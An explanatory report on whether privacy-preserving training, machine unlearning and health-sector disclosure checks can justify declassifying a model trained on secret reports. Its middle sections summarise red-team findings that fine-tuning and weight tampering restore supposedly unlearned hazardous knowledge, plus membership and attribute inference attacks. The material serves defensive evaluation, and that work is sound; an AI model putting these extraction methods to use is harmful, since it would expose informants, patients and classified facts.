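### Whether language has a natural unit

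Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, argue that the difficulty lies in language itself. Differential privacy was designed for data such as a medical survey, where each person supplies one record containing everything private about them, so hiding that record's influence hides their secrets. In text, one person's secrets can also appear in what other people write. In their example, Alice tells Bob about her divorce and Bob tells Charlie. Deleting everything Alice wrote would still leave her secret in Bob's messages.

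In a real case from the Enron emails, an employee sent his wife's social security number to a colleague. She had written none of the emails, so a guarantee that protected only the people who wrote them would not have covered her. An informant is in the same position, because analysts write the reports that mention him. If the guarantee treated everything by one analyst as a unit, it would protect that analyst's work but leave the informant exposed in her colleagues' reports.

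Brown and colleagues also reject the idea that information becomes less sensitive as more people share it. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents, for a year before they published anything, and governments routinely share secrets with thousands of employees. But differential privacy protects a secret less with each additional record that contains it, so the protection is weakest for secrets that large groups have to know. Ideally, the guarantee would cover each secret, so that adding or removing every trace of it barely changed the model. Somebody would first have to find every trace, though, and one of the main attractions of differential privacy is that it avoids that search.

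They conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people meant to be public. As a compromise, they suggest fine-tuning on private data if only the data's owner will use the model. For a government, this comes close to labelling by source, since the weights would stay with people who are already allowed to see the documents.

The argument is sound, but it is less damaging for an intelligence agency than for a company that trains on private messages. Brown and colleagues accept that the guarantee works where a secret stays inside one unit. An agency can make its units larger, and it has better records for doing so than a messaging service. Its reports are numbered and often carry the name of a programme or a code for the source. Classification guides list many of the facts the agency wants to protect.

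### Wider units

Sinha and McKenna say that protecting whole users would be better than protecting sequences when the data clearly belongs to particular users. The agency could go further and treat everything from one source or one programme as a single record. The training program would then clip the combined gradient of all those reports to length C, and ε = 2 would apply to the whole group.

Fewer units mean more noise, because the program divides the noise by the number of units in a batch. Suppose that the agency's 10,000 reports come from 500 sources and 20 programmes, that σ stays the same, and that every unit enters every batch:

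| Protected unit | Number of units | Noise in each update | What the guarantee misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 10,000 | 1× | The same secret in other reports |
| Source | 500 | 20× | Reports from others that mention the source |
| Programme | 20 | 500× | Facts that several programmes share |

*Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) protected whole users instead of single emails in the Enron dataset, which turned about 80,000 messages into 148 units. VaultGemma's developers had billions of units and could use batches of half a million to reduce the effect of the noise. The agency would struggle with 10,000 units, and with 20 its model would probably learn nothing useful.

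Clipping makes this worse for large programmes. A programme with 2,000 reports can change the weights no more in one update than a programme with a single report, so most of the information specific to the larger programme is lost.

The agency could also try to build a unit around each secret in its classification guides. It would put every report that mentions the sensor into one unit and every report that mentions the informant into another. But some reports mention both, so the agency would have to merge the two units or accept a weaker guarantee for the overlap. In a collection full of cross-references, merging could soon put nearly every report into one unit. A guarantee for that unit would mean that the model had learned almost nothing from the collection.

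A less demanding alternative is to limit how often each known secret may appear. If at most three reports mention the informant, and the agency trains at ε = 0.67 per report, his combined guarantee is an ε of about 2. The agency would have to discard the other reports about him, and the guarantee would fail if its search missed reports that describe him without naming him.

### Which secrets could justify a lower label

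A privacy guarantee could support a lower label for secrets that stay inside one protected unit. Names in personnel or medical files are good candidates, as is an informant who appears in a single report. An official could fairly decide that an increase from 1 in 10,000 to 7 in 10,000 falls short of the executive order's standard of reasonably expected damage. The same official should be much more reluctant to decide this if a foreign service already has a shortlist of two.

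| Secret | Usual spread | Could a guarantee of ε = 2 support a lower label? |
|---|---|---|
| Informant named once | One report | Yes, unless outsiders have a shortlist |
| Informant with many reports | One source's reports and some others | Only with the source as the unit, and only if other reports omit him |
| Possession of a certain telegram | One document, perhaps quoted elsewhere | Perhaps, if 88% certainty would do no serious harm |
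| Range of a sensor | Thousands of documents | No |
| Subjects the agency writes about | Almost every report | No |

For the last two, the noise may happen to keep the secret out, but the agency would have to establish that by testing, and the guarantee would add nothing to the tests. The guarantee also doesn't cover a new secret that emerges from many harmless documents, because such a secret is by definition a pattern across records.

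A weights file carries a single label, so one secret that appears in many reports keeps the whole file at that secret's classification level. The agency's ten thousand reports almost certainly contain several such secrets. The agency could remove every report that touches on them, train with differential privacy on the rest, and rely on the guarantee to protect the rare details that remain. This might be worthwhile for a large and varied collection, such as millions of visa applications, where each person's secrets are mostly in one application and there are enough applications to limit the effect of the noise. With only ten thousand reports, the summariser would probably be worse than an ordinary public model that is given two approved samples with each question.

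## Attempts to remove knowledge from trained weights

Suppose the agency trains a second summariser on 10,000 reports it believes are unclassified, and runs it on an unclassified network. Six months later, a reviewer discovers that 12 of the reports were Secret. Security staff call this a spill. When Secret files turn up on ordinary computers, they normally isolate the affected machines and drives, trace where copies have gone, and then wipe or destroy the media.

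The routine works for the training set but less well for the model, because nobody can pick the effect of 12 reports out of the weights the way a program can overwrite a file on a drive. The agency could destroy the weights file as it would a contaminated drive, but it would then lose the model. It would rather remove what the model learned from the reports, which researchers call machine unlearning.

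*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two aims of unlearning. One is to remove the influence of certain training data from the weights. The other is to suppress certain content in the model's answers, whether or not the weights still hold it. Suppression might be enough for a company that wants its chatbot to stop repeating somebody's address, but it is not enough for an agency that wants to leave the weights on a network where somebody could steal them.

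### Exact unlearning

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) sets a strict standard for removal. Training on a record and then unlearning it must produce the same distribution of models as never training on it. Differential privacy does not meet this standard, because it limits a record's influence without reducing it to zero. The definition uses a distribution because training involves chance, so two runs on identical data give different weights. Nobody can therefore confirm exact unlearning by inspecting the finished file, and the evidence has to come from the procedure that produced it.

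The simplest exact method is to delete the 12 reports and train again from the public weights. That is cheap for a small fine-tuning run, but the cost mounts up if spills keep happening. Bourtoule and colleagues designed a cheaper procedure called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

1. The developer divides the training data into shards, with each record in only one shard.
2. A separate model learns from each shard, and no information passes between the models.
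3. Within a shard, the developer adds the data one slice at a time and saves a copy of the weights before each new slice.
4. When somebody uses the system, a program combines the models' answers by a vote or an average.
5. To remove a record, the developer finds its shard, goes back to the copy saved before its slice, and retrains that one model from there without the record.

Suppose training on all 10,000 reports costs $100,000 and the cost is proportional to the amount of data. With 20 shards of 500 reports, retraining one shard costs $5,000. Slicing reduces the cost further if the report being removed entered training late.

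| Reports to remove | Method | Retraining cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrain everything | $100,000 |
| 1 | 20 shards | $5,000 |
| 1 | 20 shards of 50 slices | $200 to $5,000, about $3,400 on average |
| 12, all in one shard | 20 shards | $5,000 |
| 12, scattered at random | 20 shards | About $46,000 on average |

The last row is high because 12 scattered reports will hit about nine of the 20 shards. An agency could guard against this by putting each office's reports in the same shard, since a careless office is likely to cause several errors at once. Bourtoule and colleagues tested a similar idea. They grouped records by how likely their owners were to ask for deletion, which saved more time.

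SISA's measured savings were smaller than the best case. With 20 shards of 50 slices, it was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for eight deletions from a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection, it was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and accuracy fell by about 19 points because each model was trained on too few examples. Starting from an already trained model reduced that loss to about two points, which is encouraging for the agency because it also starts from public weights. However, these models all sort items into categories, which is a different task from writing a summary.

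Tiwari and colleagues' add-ons for separate security domains are in effect shards of a language model, so after a spill the agency could retrain only the add-ons whose training data included the spilled material.

The agency must choose such a design before training because, as Bogen and colleagues point out, these methods can't be applied to a model already trained in the ordinary way. SISA also adds to the clean-up, since twenty shards of 50 slices leave up to 1,000 saved copies of weights. Every copy made after a Secret report entered its shard is contaminated. Staff would have to find and destroy those copies, along with the old model, its backups and any other model built from it.

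### Approximate unlearning

Approximate methods start from the finished weights and adjust them. The developer normally assembles a forget set, which contains the unwanted material or something like it, and a retain set of text on which the model should perform as before. One common method, gradient difference, minimises

L = −L_forget + α × L_retain

The minus sign reverses ordinary training, so the program changes the weights to make the model worse at predicting the forget set. The second term keeps the model good at everything else, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

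*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reviews several alternatives. A developer can train a copy of the model on the forget set, work out how its weights changed, and subtract that change from the original model's weights. The developer can also train the model to say "I don't know" or to replace sensitive names with invented ones. Representation misdirection, or RMU, alters the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. It pushes them towards noise when the model reads text like the forget set and keeps them close to what they were on other text.

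Some approximate methods come with a proof that the result resembles a retrained model, but Bogen and colleagues say nearly all of these apply to models simpler than chatbots. Other techniques leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model runs, for instance by filtering its answers. *K-Bench* (2026) groups these with unlearning, but they cannot support a lower classification for the weights, since a thief would not run the filter. A filter must also recognise what it blocks, so one that lists an informant's name is itself Secret.

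### An early success and its limits

In 2024 approximate unlearning looked promising. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) released about 4,000 multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions test knowledge close to the hazardous material because publishing the material itself would have been dangerous.

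"The WMDP Benchmark" introduced an early version of RMU. On a model with seven billion weights, the method reduced the score on the benchmark's biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%. The score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, though the model lost much of its knowledge of basic virology.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the knowledge was still in the model. A simple program that read the model's internal activations did only slightly better than chance at picking the right answers. They then ran an automated search for prompts that would draw the knowledge out of a larger model. The search succeeded on the original version in fewer than 50 steps but had not succeeded on the unlearned version after 2,500. They concluded that their method did more than mask the information. But the search covered just two questions, and neither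 test changed the weights, which anyone who stole the model could do.

### Testing for hidden knowledge

Further training can restore an unlearned answer either by uncovering knowledge still in the weights or by teaching the model the answer again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test to distinguish the two. They collected facts that nobody could infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and divided them into five groups of 157. After unlearning all five groups, they retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. Any improvement on the fifth group had to come from knowledge still in the weights.

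They compared each unlearned model with the original after the same retraining:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

For facts learned in the first round of training, retraining restored at least 88% of the model's original accuracy after each of the three unlearning methods tested, including RMU. Guessing inflates this figure a little. If the original model scored 80%, restoring 88% of that score would mean recovering more than four-fifths of its accuracy above chance. Even when RMU was applied so strongly that the model's accuracy on other subjects collapsed, retraining still brought back most of the forgotten facts.

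The agency's Secret reports entered through fine-tuning, and the results for fine-tuned facts were better. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on the birthdays of invented people, then tried to remove them. Two of the methods, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, had recovery rates below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2%, so little or nothing seems to have been recovered. The recovery rate for RMU was still high. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes, which are easier to reverse, but they tried only one set of fine-tuned facts.

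A second experiment with birthdays gives reason not to rely on that result. Researchers taught the model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the facts had to still be in the weights. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining raised it to 83%. Fine-tuned facts can therefore also remain in the weights when a model scores poorly after unlearning.

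Their definition of removal is useful for classification. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method. U has removed the answer if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If the informant had had a different name, the cleaned weights would be no different except by chance. Deeb and Roger accept that their test cannot establish this. Successful recovery proves that information was present, but a failure may only mean that the model hides each fact in a different way.

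The test also resembles a realistic threat. A foreign intelligence service that had obtained a few of the 12 Secret reports might use them to extract the contents of the rest.

### Stronger attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared eight unlearning methods. They produced 65 models that had supposedly lost hazardous biological knowledge and tested them with 11 attacks. Five used only prompts, and six changed the model's weights or its internal activations. These are WMDP biology scores for the best version of four methods, with a score for the quality of conversation:

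| Model | Score before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Testers who could only send prompts to the rerouted model would have seen it score 28%, close to chance, and might have approved it. Someone with the weights could get it to score 66%. The only method that prevented this kind of recovery left the model barely able to hold a conversation.

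Che and colleagues did some of their retraining on biology papers, so the models may have learned a few answers from them. That is unlikely to explain most of the recovery, since the researchers could undo leading methods within 16 steps of further training, which is far too few to teach a subject. A model's resistance to tampering was also a good predictor of its resistance to prompt attacks. Retraining usually recovered more knowledge than the best prompts did, so it gives a cautious estimate of what outsiders could extract, even if they can only query the model.

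*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of newer methods often say their defences survive further training on thousands of examples or more, but outside testers have undone the best ones within several hundred steps. Even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, which is no obstacle to an intelligence service. Casper and colleagues also raise the possibility that no method applied after training can deeply remove some kinds of knowledge.

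Unlearning may be easier to reverse in larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that, as models grew, RMU's resistance to retraining declined faster than that of removing the data before training. Park, Shin and Woo (2026), in *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal*, found that when developers unlearned one batch of data after another, models could begin to recognise samples from earlier batches again, and they propose a method that reduces this. Without such a method, an agency that removed a second spill from a model might partly undo its removal of the first.

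Unlearning can fail even when the user has no access to the weights. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) reports that many methods failed once a user corrected the model or continued an earlier conversation. The study covered only two mid-sized models and multiple-choice questions, but its criticism of testing each question only once is convincing.

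### What a model can infer from the remaining data

Bogen and colleagues argue that even exact retraining does not remove what a model can infer from the remaining data. One of their examples is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with permissive licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because its training data included people's holiday photographs from Disney parks. In another example, a developer removes one person's records and retrains the model. A user then supplies that person's age and address, and the model infers an illness from the records of similar people.

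Users can reintroduce removed information through their prompts. If somebody pastes a Secret paragraph into a question, a retrained model can explain it as well as the original could.

Part of the agency's first problem is finding the data, since the other 9,988 reports may quote or paraphrase the Secret ones. The agency also has to decide how much to remove, because removing every document about the same port would erase much harmless knowledge from the model.

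If the search is thorough and the retrained model can still produce something secret, it must have done so by combining unclassified documents. Retraining without the 12 reports does not resolve this compilation problem.

Barez and colleagues argue that after one route to a harmful result is removed from a model, the model may rebuild it from ordinary chemistry or programming knowledge that it needs for legitimate work. Removal can also weaken a model's safeguards, since a model without knowledge of security flaws cannot avoid them. They consider unlearning most workable for removing specific, identifiable data, and a spill of 12 known reports fits that description. Even then, they say, existing checks give only a probability that the data is gone, while the law tends to assume that a record is either deleted or not.

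### The case for durable removal

The best evidence that unlearning can last comes from *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025), though its first experiment shows that nearly identical behaviour does not prove removal. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone, then trained the first to copy the second's predictions until the two behaved almost identically. When they retrained both on Korean, the first learned it much faster, so it had retained something that its answers did not reveal.

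Next they trained a new model, starting from random weights, on the same predictions. It learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen any. This suggested that developers could remove knowledge by suppressing it in the old model with an ordinary approximate method, then training a new model to copy the old one's answers, a process called distillation. The hidden knowledge stays in the old weights because the new model receives only the answers.

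To save computing, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights instead of starting afresh:

new starting weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random noise

Setting α to 0 leaves the weights unchanged, and setting it to 1 discards them entirely. β sets the strength of the noise. At its strongest setting, the method resisted retraining as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data did, while using 60–80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, which helps when nobody can find every unwanted document. Distillation also made unlearning more durable on the WMDP questions.

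Other researchers report progress with different methods. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, add noise to the weights and offer theoretical guarantees, along with evidence that their method resists retraining. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that resists retraining better than several rivals but less well than a model retrained without the data. According to *DETER* (2026), a subject is harder to restore if it is suppressed during the first round of training than if it is unlearned later, but this approach does not help once a model has been trained on classified data.

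Distillation has the strongest claim to removing knowledge because it trains a new set of weights on the old model's answers. If those answers make an informant's name no more likely than any other name, the new model cannot learn it from them. But the main experiments used models with about 100 million weights and measured how quickly a model relearned a language or a kind of arithmetic. An informant's name is a single fact, and a thief who doesn't know it can't use it for retraining. The agency would need to know whether any trace of the name had passed to the new model through the old model's answers, and the experiments did not test this. Distillation also takes nearly as much computation as retraining, so an agency that can identify all 12 reports would do better to retrain without them.

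### Evidence that could justify a downgrade

An official could accept a documented exact retraining as proof that the new weights do not derive from the Secret reports. The proof would rest on records of the process:

- a check that training started from the original public weights, or from a copy saved before any Secret report entered
- a list of every document in the new training set, and the results of a search for copies, quotations and paraphrases of the Secret reports
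- a review of the training code by somebody outside the development team, who also confirms that the approved code ran
- a record that staff destroyed the old weights and everything built from them, or moved them to a Secret network

The new weights would then take whatever classification the remaining documents justify, subject to the usual check for compilation. Tests for leaks would still be worthwhile because they could catch a mistake in the records.

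No published test would justify moving weights from Secret to Unclassified if the agency has only edited them. Outside testers have so often restored knowledge that editing was supposed to remove that an official should expect a capable thief to do the same. Editing could still be a useful stopgap while the agency trains a replacement. The agency could move the model to a Secret network and edit it to make accidental leaks to its users less likely.

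The birthday results leave some hope that fine-tuned models could be downgraded without the expense of retraining, and an agency could test this without risking real secrets. It could fine-tune a public model on realistic reports full of invented names, unlearn them, and give outside testers the weights and half of the names. If several independent teams failed to recover the other half, from models as large as the one the agency uses, an official would have some basis for a limited downgrade, perhaps from Top Secret to Secret. Declassifying the weights entirely should still require retraining, because the agency could not recall them if a later method recovered the secrets.

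## Releasing trained models from secure health data environments

Staff who look after patient records already have to decide whether a trained model may leave a secure system. In Britain, approved researchers often study such records in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that they log in to remotely and that has no open internet access. Staff replace names and other direct identifiers with codes before the researchers see the records. Researchers who want to take anything away, such as a graph for a journal article, have to ask the staff. Two staff members typically check each item, according to a consensus statement by SACRO (2023), a project to automate part of this checking.

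Staff can check a table of results fairly easily, for example by making sure that no figure describes fewer than a set number of patients. They can't check a model this way, because nobody can tell by looking at the weights which patients influenced them. *Disclosure control of machine learning models from trusted research environments (TRE)* (Mansouri-Benssassi, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reported that few environments supported model training, partly because staff had no practical guidance on releasing trained models.

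The British project GRAIMATTER aimed to provide that guidance. Its proposals appeared in *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), from DARE UK, a national programme for research on sensitive data. The project considered three threats: a careless researcher who leaves patient data in a model file, a dishonest one who hides it there, and an outsider who attacks the model after its release.

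### From application to release

DARE UK recommends that researchers and staff agree on a plan before training begins. Researchers sign a declaration that they will keep to the approved controls, let staff attack the model, and report any personal data they find in it. When they ask for release, they hand over the model in a standard format, all the code that produced it, and their own assessment of its accuracy. If a company is reluctant to reveal its methods, staff can sign a confidentiality agreement.

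Staff also hold back some records that the researchers never see, because testing for a leak means comparing the model's outputs for patients it was trained on with its outputs for other patients. Staff have to split the records by patient, since someone with several hospital stays could otherwise appear in both groups. If the model does much worse on the held-back patients than the researchers reported, it has probably fitted its training data too closely, which is a warning sign of a leak.

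Staff then read the training code and compare the size of the model file with the size of the training data. The model should normally be far smaller, but some statistical software saves a copy of the data with it by default. DARE UK makes an exception for large neural networks. The size check would not help with the intelligence agency's summariser, whose file is far larger than its training reports.

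Staff then simulate attacks. To test for membership inference, they give an attack program the model's answers for some patients, labelled by whether each patient was in the training data, and check whether it can correctly classify the remaining patients as in or out of that data. DARE UK calls this the worst case because a real attacker would rarely have those labels.

In the other main test, attribute inference, the attacker knows most of a patient's record and tries to fill in a missing item, such as blood pressure. Staff compare two groups:

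attribute risk ratio = share of training patients whose missing item the attack gets right / share of held-back patients whose missing item it gets right

If the attack succeeds for 30% of the training patients and 10% of the others, the ratio is 3, and the model has retained something about the people in its training data. A ratio of 1 means the model has learned only a general pattern, such as a link between age and blood pressure, that works equally well for people who weren't in the training data.

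DARE UK warns staff not to judge these tests by averages alone. Suppose an attack identifies 50 of 10,000 training patients with certainty and can only guess about the rest. The attack's AUC, the usual average measure, would be 0.5025, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The model would look safe although 50 people had lost their privacy. Staff should also check how many patients an attack identifies while making very few false identifications.

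### Safer tools and riskier models

Researchers can avoid some failures by using what DARE UK calls safe wrappers, which are versions of familiar training software that warn about risky settings. A decision tree, for instance, sorts patients into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions. The usual software allows a group of one patient, but the wrapper warns against groups smaller than five. Researchers can override the warning, but the staff will see that they did.

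The wrapper also saves a copy of the model when training ends and compares it with the one submitted for release. In one demonstration, someone trained a model with risky settings and then edited the file to show safe ones. The wrapper listed both changes and recommended refusing the release.

A researcher can undermine differential privacy without editing anything. Private training adds random noise, so repeated runs produce different models. If a researcher trains fifty and picks the one that most resembles a model trained without privacy, that choice reveals information about the data, and the privacy guarantee no longer holds. DARE UK therefore wants staff to choose the random starting number for the released version.

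Some models need extra care because they store training examples. A k-nearest-neighbours model compares each new patient with the most similar past patients, so it has to contain all the training records. A support vector machine keeps a selection of them. In one of DARE UK's case studies, based on a public set of anonymised hospital data, checkers found patient records stored in a model for predicting survival and refused to release it. To use such methods, researchers can group the data first, use differential privacy, or train on artificial records made with differential privacy. DARE UK recommends similar precautions for deep learning models, including language models.

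After approval, staff record the model in a public register of data uses. The model's licence should forbid recipients from attacking it, using it for another purpose or training it further. The organisation legally responsible for the data can set an expiry date for the model or recall it, though DARE UK accepts that a recall may be technically impossible once the weights are openly available.

### Which health models leaked

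The GRAIMATTER researchers ran 1,066,950 experiments on several public, tabular health datasets. They trained seven kinds of model with many settings, and reported results only for models accurate enough to be useful. Decision trees, random forests (collections of decision trees that vote) and support vector machines could all leak information about their training data.

Whether a model leaked depended heavily on the data. With many settings, membership inference against a random forest did no better than guessing on one dataset and succeeded completely on another. A hospital therefore has little reason to trust a design just because it was approved at another hospital. Of the remaining settings, some were risky on every dataset and others on none. The researchers suggest basing the wrappers' limits on settings that proved risky in at least one experiment.

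The results also depended on the attack method. Many models withstood a more realistic attack but failed the worst-case test. DARE UK considers it dangerous to release these models, because a later method might exploit the weakness. That seems right, since nobody can take back weights once they are released.

A model can also reveal one kind of information about the patients in its training data but not another. The researchers attacked a random forest trained on records of hospital deaths. They could infer whether a patient had high blood pressure more often for patients in the training data than for others, but this was not true of one category of heart disease. Staff and researchers therefore have to agree in advance which items are sensitive.

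The researchers also tried to use a model's settings to predict whether it would leak, which would avoid training models that later fail. Their prediction program, trained on results from one hospital dataset, identified 87% of the vulnerable random forests trained on another. Because it missed the rest, it would work as an early warning but could not replace the attacks.

None of this transfers directly to the agency's summariser, which the agency built from a model pretrained on outside data. The project excluded such models, along with images. In the nearest health evidence, language models that Li, Qian and colleagues fine-tuned on Yale hospital records reproduced passages from those records, so staff would presumably have refused to release the models. Replacing names with codes does not remove the problem. CMS's *When AI forgets to forget* (2026), a law firm's note, describes MIT research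 in which some large models trained on de-identified records appeared to memorise parts of them.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes SACRO-ML, a free software package developed from the wrappers and attacks. It produces a report of its results for staff who are not specialists. The developers kept the worst-case test because staff cannot control which attacks people will use after a release, and they call its result an upper bound on the risk.

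"Upper bound" is too strong if it suggests a guarantee. The membership test works from the model's answers, so someone who analyses the weights directly might learn more. The test also deliberately assumes a very well-informed attacker, but not the most skilled one, because its attack program is itself a trained model, by default a random forest, and can miss patterns that a better one would find.

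The NHS has begun to use the package. From March 2025, VISTA, a 14-month project with £393,725 in funding, tested it in the secure data environment for the East of England. The environment's *Eastern England SDE Researcher Model Disclosure Control SOP*, published in March 2026, tells researchers to check their settings during development and submit documents about the model's purpose and training. Checkers then release the model, ask for changes or refuse. According to DARE UK's *VISTA*, the project safely trained models and exported their outputs, which allowed work that had not been feasible before. This shows that the procedure is practical, but it doesn't show how many leaks the procedure would miss.

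At the University of Dundee, the Health Informatics Centre (HIC) runs a similar service. HIC's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models* explains that a technical expert attacks each model using full access to its weights, and that the centre may refuse to release the model. HIC also applies its checks when researchers move a model between projects inside the environment, treating the transfer as an export followed by an import. This is close to a need-to-know rule, because permission to see one project's records does not extend to a model somebody else trained on them.

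HIC uses different evidence for models leaving its environment and models entering it. A model that leaves must withstand attacks, which resembles labelling by recovery. For a model that enters, researchers must show that it was trained only on data that HIC is allowed to hold, which is closer to labelling by source. The difference makes sense because HIC has the training records for its own models and can test against them, but it usually has no such records for a model from elsewhere.

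Recent guidance tries to match the effort spent on a model to its risk. The *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025) sorts models into a few groups, so that staff need only agree which group a new model belongs to. Models that store training examples need anonymised training data or restricted access, and staff must simulate attacks on models in other groups. Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How to safely RELEASE-AI models*, add tiers based on how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do. Their framework has 28 statements covering a project from design to release, and each names the person responsible.

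### What a clean test proves

Suppose a model learned from 10,000 patient records. Testers choose 3,000 at random, try to recover each one, and fail every time. If the true share of recoverable records is p, the chance of seeing no recoveries is about (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

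The testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of the records are recoverable, which still allows about 10 in 10,000. (A more exact calculation gives 8, because they tested nearly a third of the collection.) If only one record were recoverable, a random sample of 3,000 would miss it 70% of the time, and that record might well belong to the patient with the rarest disease.

Staff hold all the training records, so they can often avoid this uncertainty by testing every record. If that isn't practical, they should at least add the records of the most unusual patients to the random sample.

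Even if the testers check every record, the result still holds only against attackers no better than they are. Suppose their method recovers only one in five of the records that a more skilled attacker could. The same clean result on 3,000 records would then allow about 50 recoverable records in 10,000. The testers can't know whether the right figure is one in five or one in fifty, because that depends on methods they don't have.

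Repeated attempts weaken the evidence further. Researchers whose model fails may retrain it and apply again. A model with a true rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-record test by luck. If researchers submit ten such models, and staff draw a fresh sample for each, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Staff who expect ten attempts would need to test about 5,300 records each time to keep the overall chance near 5%. They should therefore record every version they test, including those that fail.

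### Weights, query access or neither

Staff who are unsure whether to release a model or withhold it entirely can instead offer query access through a secure web service.

| Choice | Control that remains | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Release the weights | Licence terms | Attackers can work unseen, and a recall may be impossible |
| Offer query access | Staff choose the users, limit and log their questions, and can shut the service down | Answers can still leak, and somebody must pay to run it |
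| Keep the model inside | Staff control all use | Hospitals elsewhere cannot use it, and other scientists cannot easily check it |

DARE UK regards query access as much safer than releasing the weights. Query access may also let researchers skip privacy methods that make the model less accurate. But DARE UK goes too far in treating the answers as anonymous. In one of its own examples, a model trained on 200 invented patients predicts cancer risk. An attacker knows that a politician is 62, smokes, and has diabetes and asthma. By trying the 20 possible combinations of weight and blood pressure, the attacker finds that the politician is probably overweight with slightly raised blood pressure. A limit of a few dozen questions a day would not prevent that. Restricting access to known clinicians would help more, as would hiding the model's exact confidence in each answer.

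DARE UK also suggests building a model into a program that limits queries to it, but notes that such limits are fairly easy to hack. Anyone who has the program also has the weights in some form, so staff should test the model as if they were releasing the weights directly.

### What an intelligence agency could borrow

Much of the health procedure would suit the agency's summariser. Before training, the agency could set aside reports from each programme for later comparison. It could have testers from outside the development team attack the model with full access to its weights, and give them the power to refuse release. After a spill, staff could use a register of models and their training data to see at once which models had been trained on the misplaced reports. The agency would have to keep this register classified, so the public could not scrutinise it as they can health registers.

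HIC's rule on internal transfers may be the most useful part. An agency that treated moving a model between programmes as an export would have to ask each time whether the new users need to know what the model learned, even if everyone involved held the same clearance.

The agency would need to change the tests. Health staff protect individual patients and accept that a model will learn general patterns, which are usually the purpose of the research. The agency's secret can be a general pattern, such as a sensor's range that appears in thousands of reports. Tests that compare the model's behavior on training reports and held-back reports would find little difference, so the model would pass even if it had learned the range. The agency would also have to question the model directly about the facts in its own classification guides.

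Health staff also face a different kind of attacker from those who hold classified data. In 2022 DARE UK searched for a data breach caused by a trained model and found none. Most people who receive a health model could lose a career or a business if they broke its licence. A foreign intelligence service would ignore the licence. It could keep a stolen copy, try each new method as researchers published it, and combine the results with documents from other sources. It could continue for twenty years, and an informant's name might still be dangerous to reveal after that long.

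A clean test would therefore better support moving the summariser to another Secret network than putting it on an unclassified one. On another Secret network, the new users are cleared and identifiable, and the agency can log their questions and withdraw the model if a better attack appears.

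## European privacy and copyright rulings on whether a model contains its data

Health staff check a model before it leaves because it may still contain patients' data. Under European privacy law, whether a model contains such data is also a legal question. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whoever decides how to use such data needs a legal ground, must keep the data secure, and must respond when people ask to see it or have it erased. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so when a company trains a model on personal data, regulators have to decide whether the weights are personal data too. Judges have faced a similar question in copyright cases, where the owner of a song or photograph claims that the weights are an unlawful copy of it.

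European privacy and copyright law would not govern the intelligence agency's summariser, because the agency is American and the GDPR leaves national security to national governments. But European regulators and judges have had to explain publicly why they do or don't treat weights as data, which no classification authority is known to have done.

### The argument that some models are personal data

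In *Algorithms that remember* (2018), Veale, Binns and Edwards made an early case for treating some weights as personal data. Lawyers at the time mostly thought of models as intellectual property. Companies had begun to trade models instead of the data behind them, partly because privacy law restricted the trade in data.

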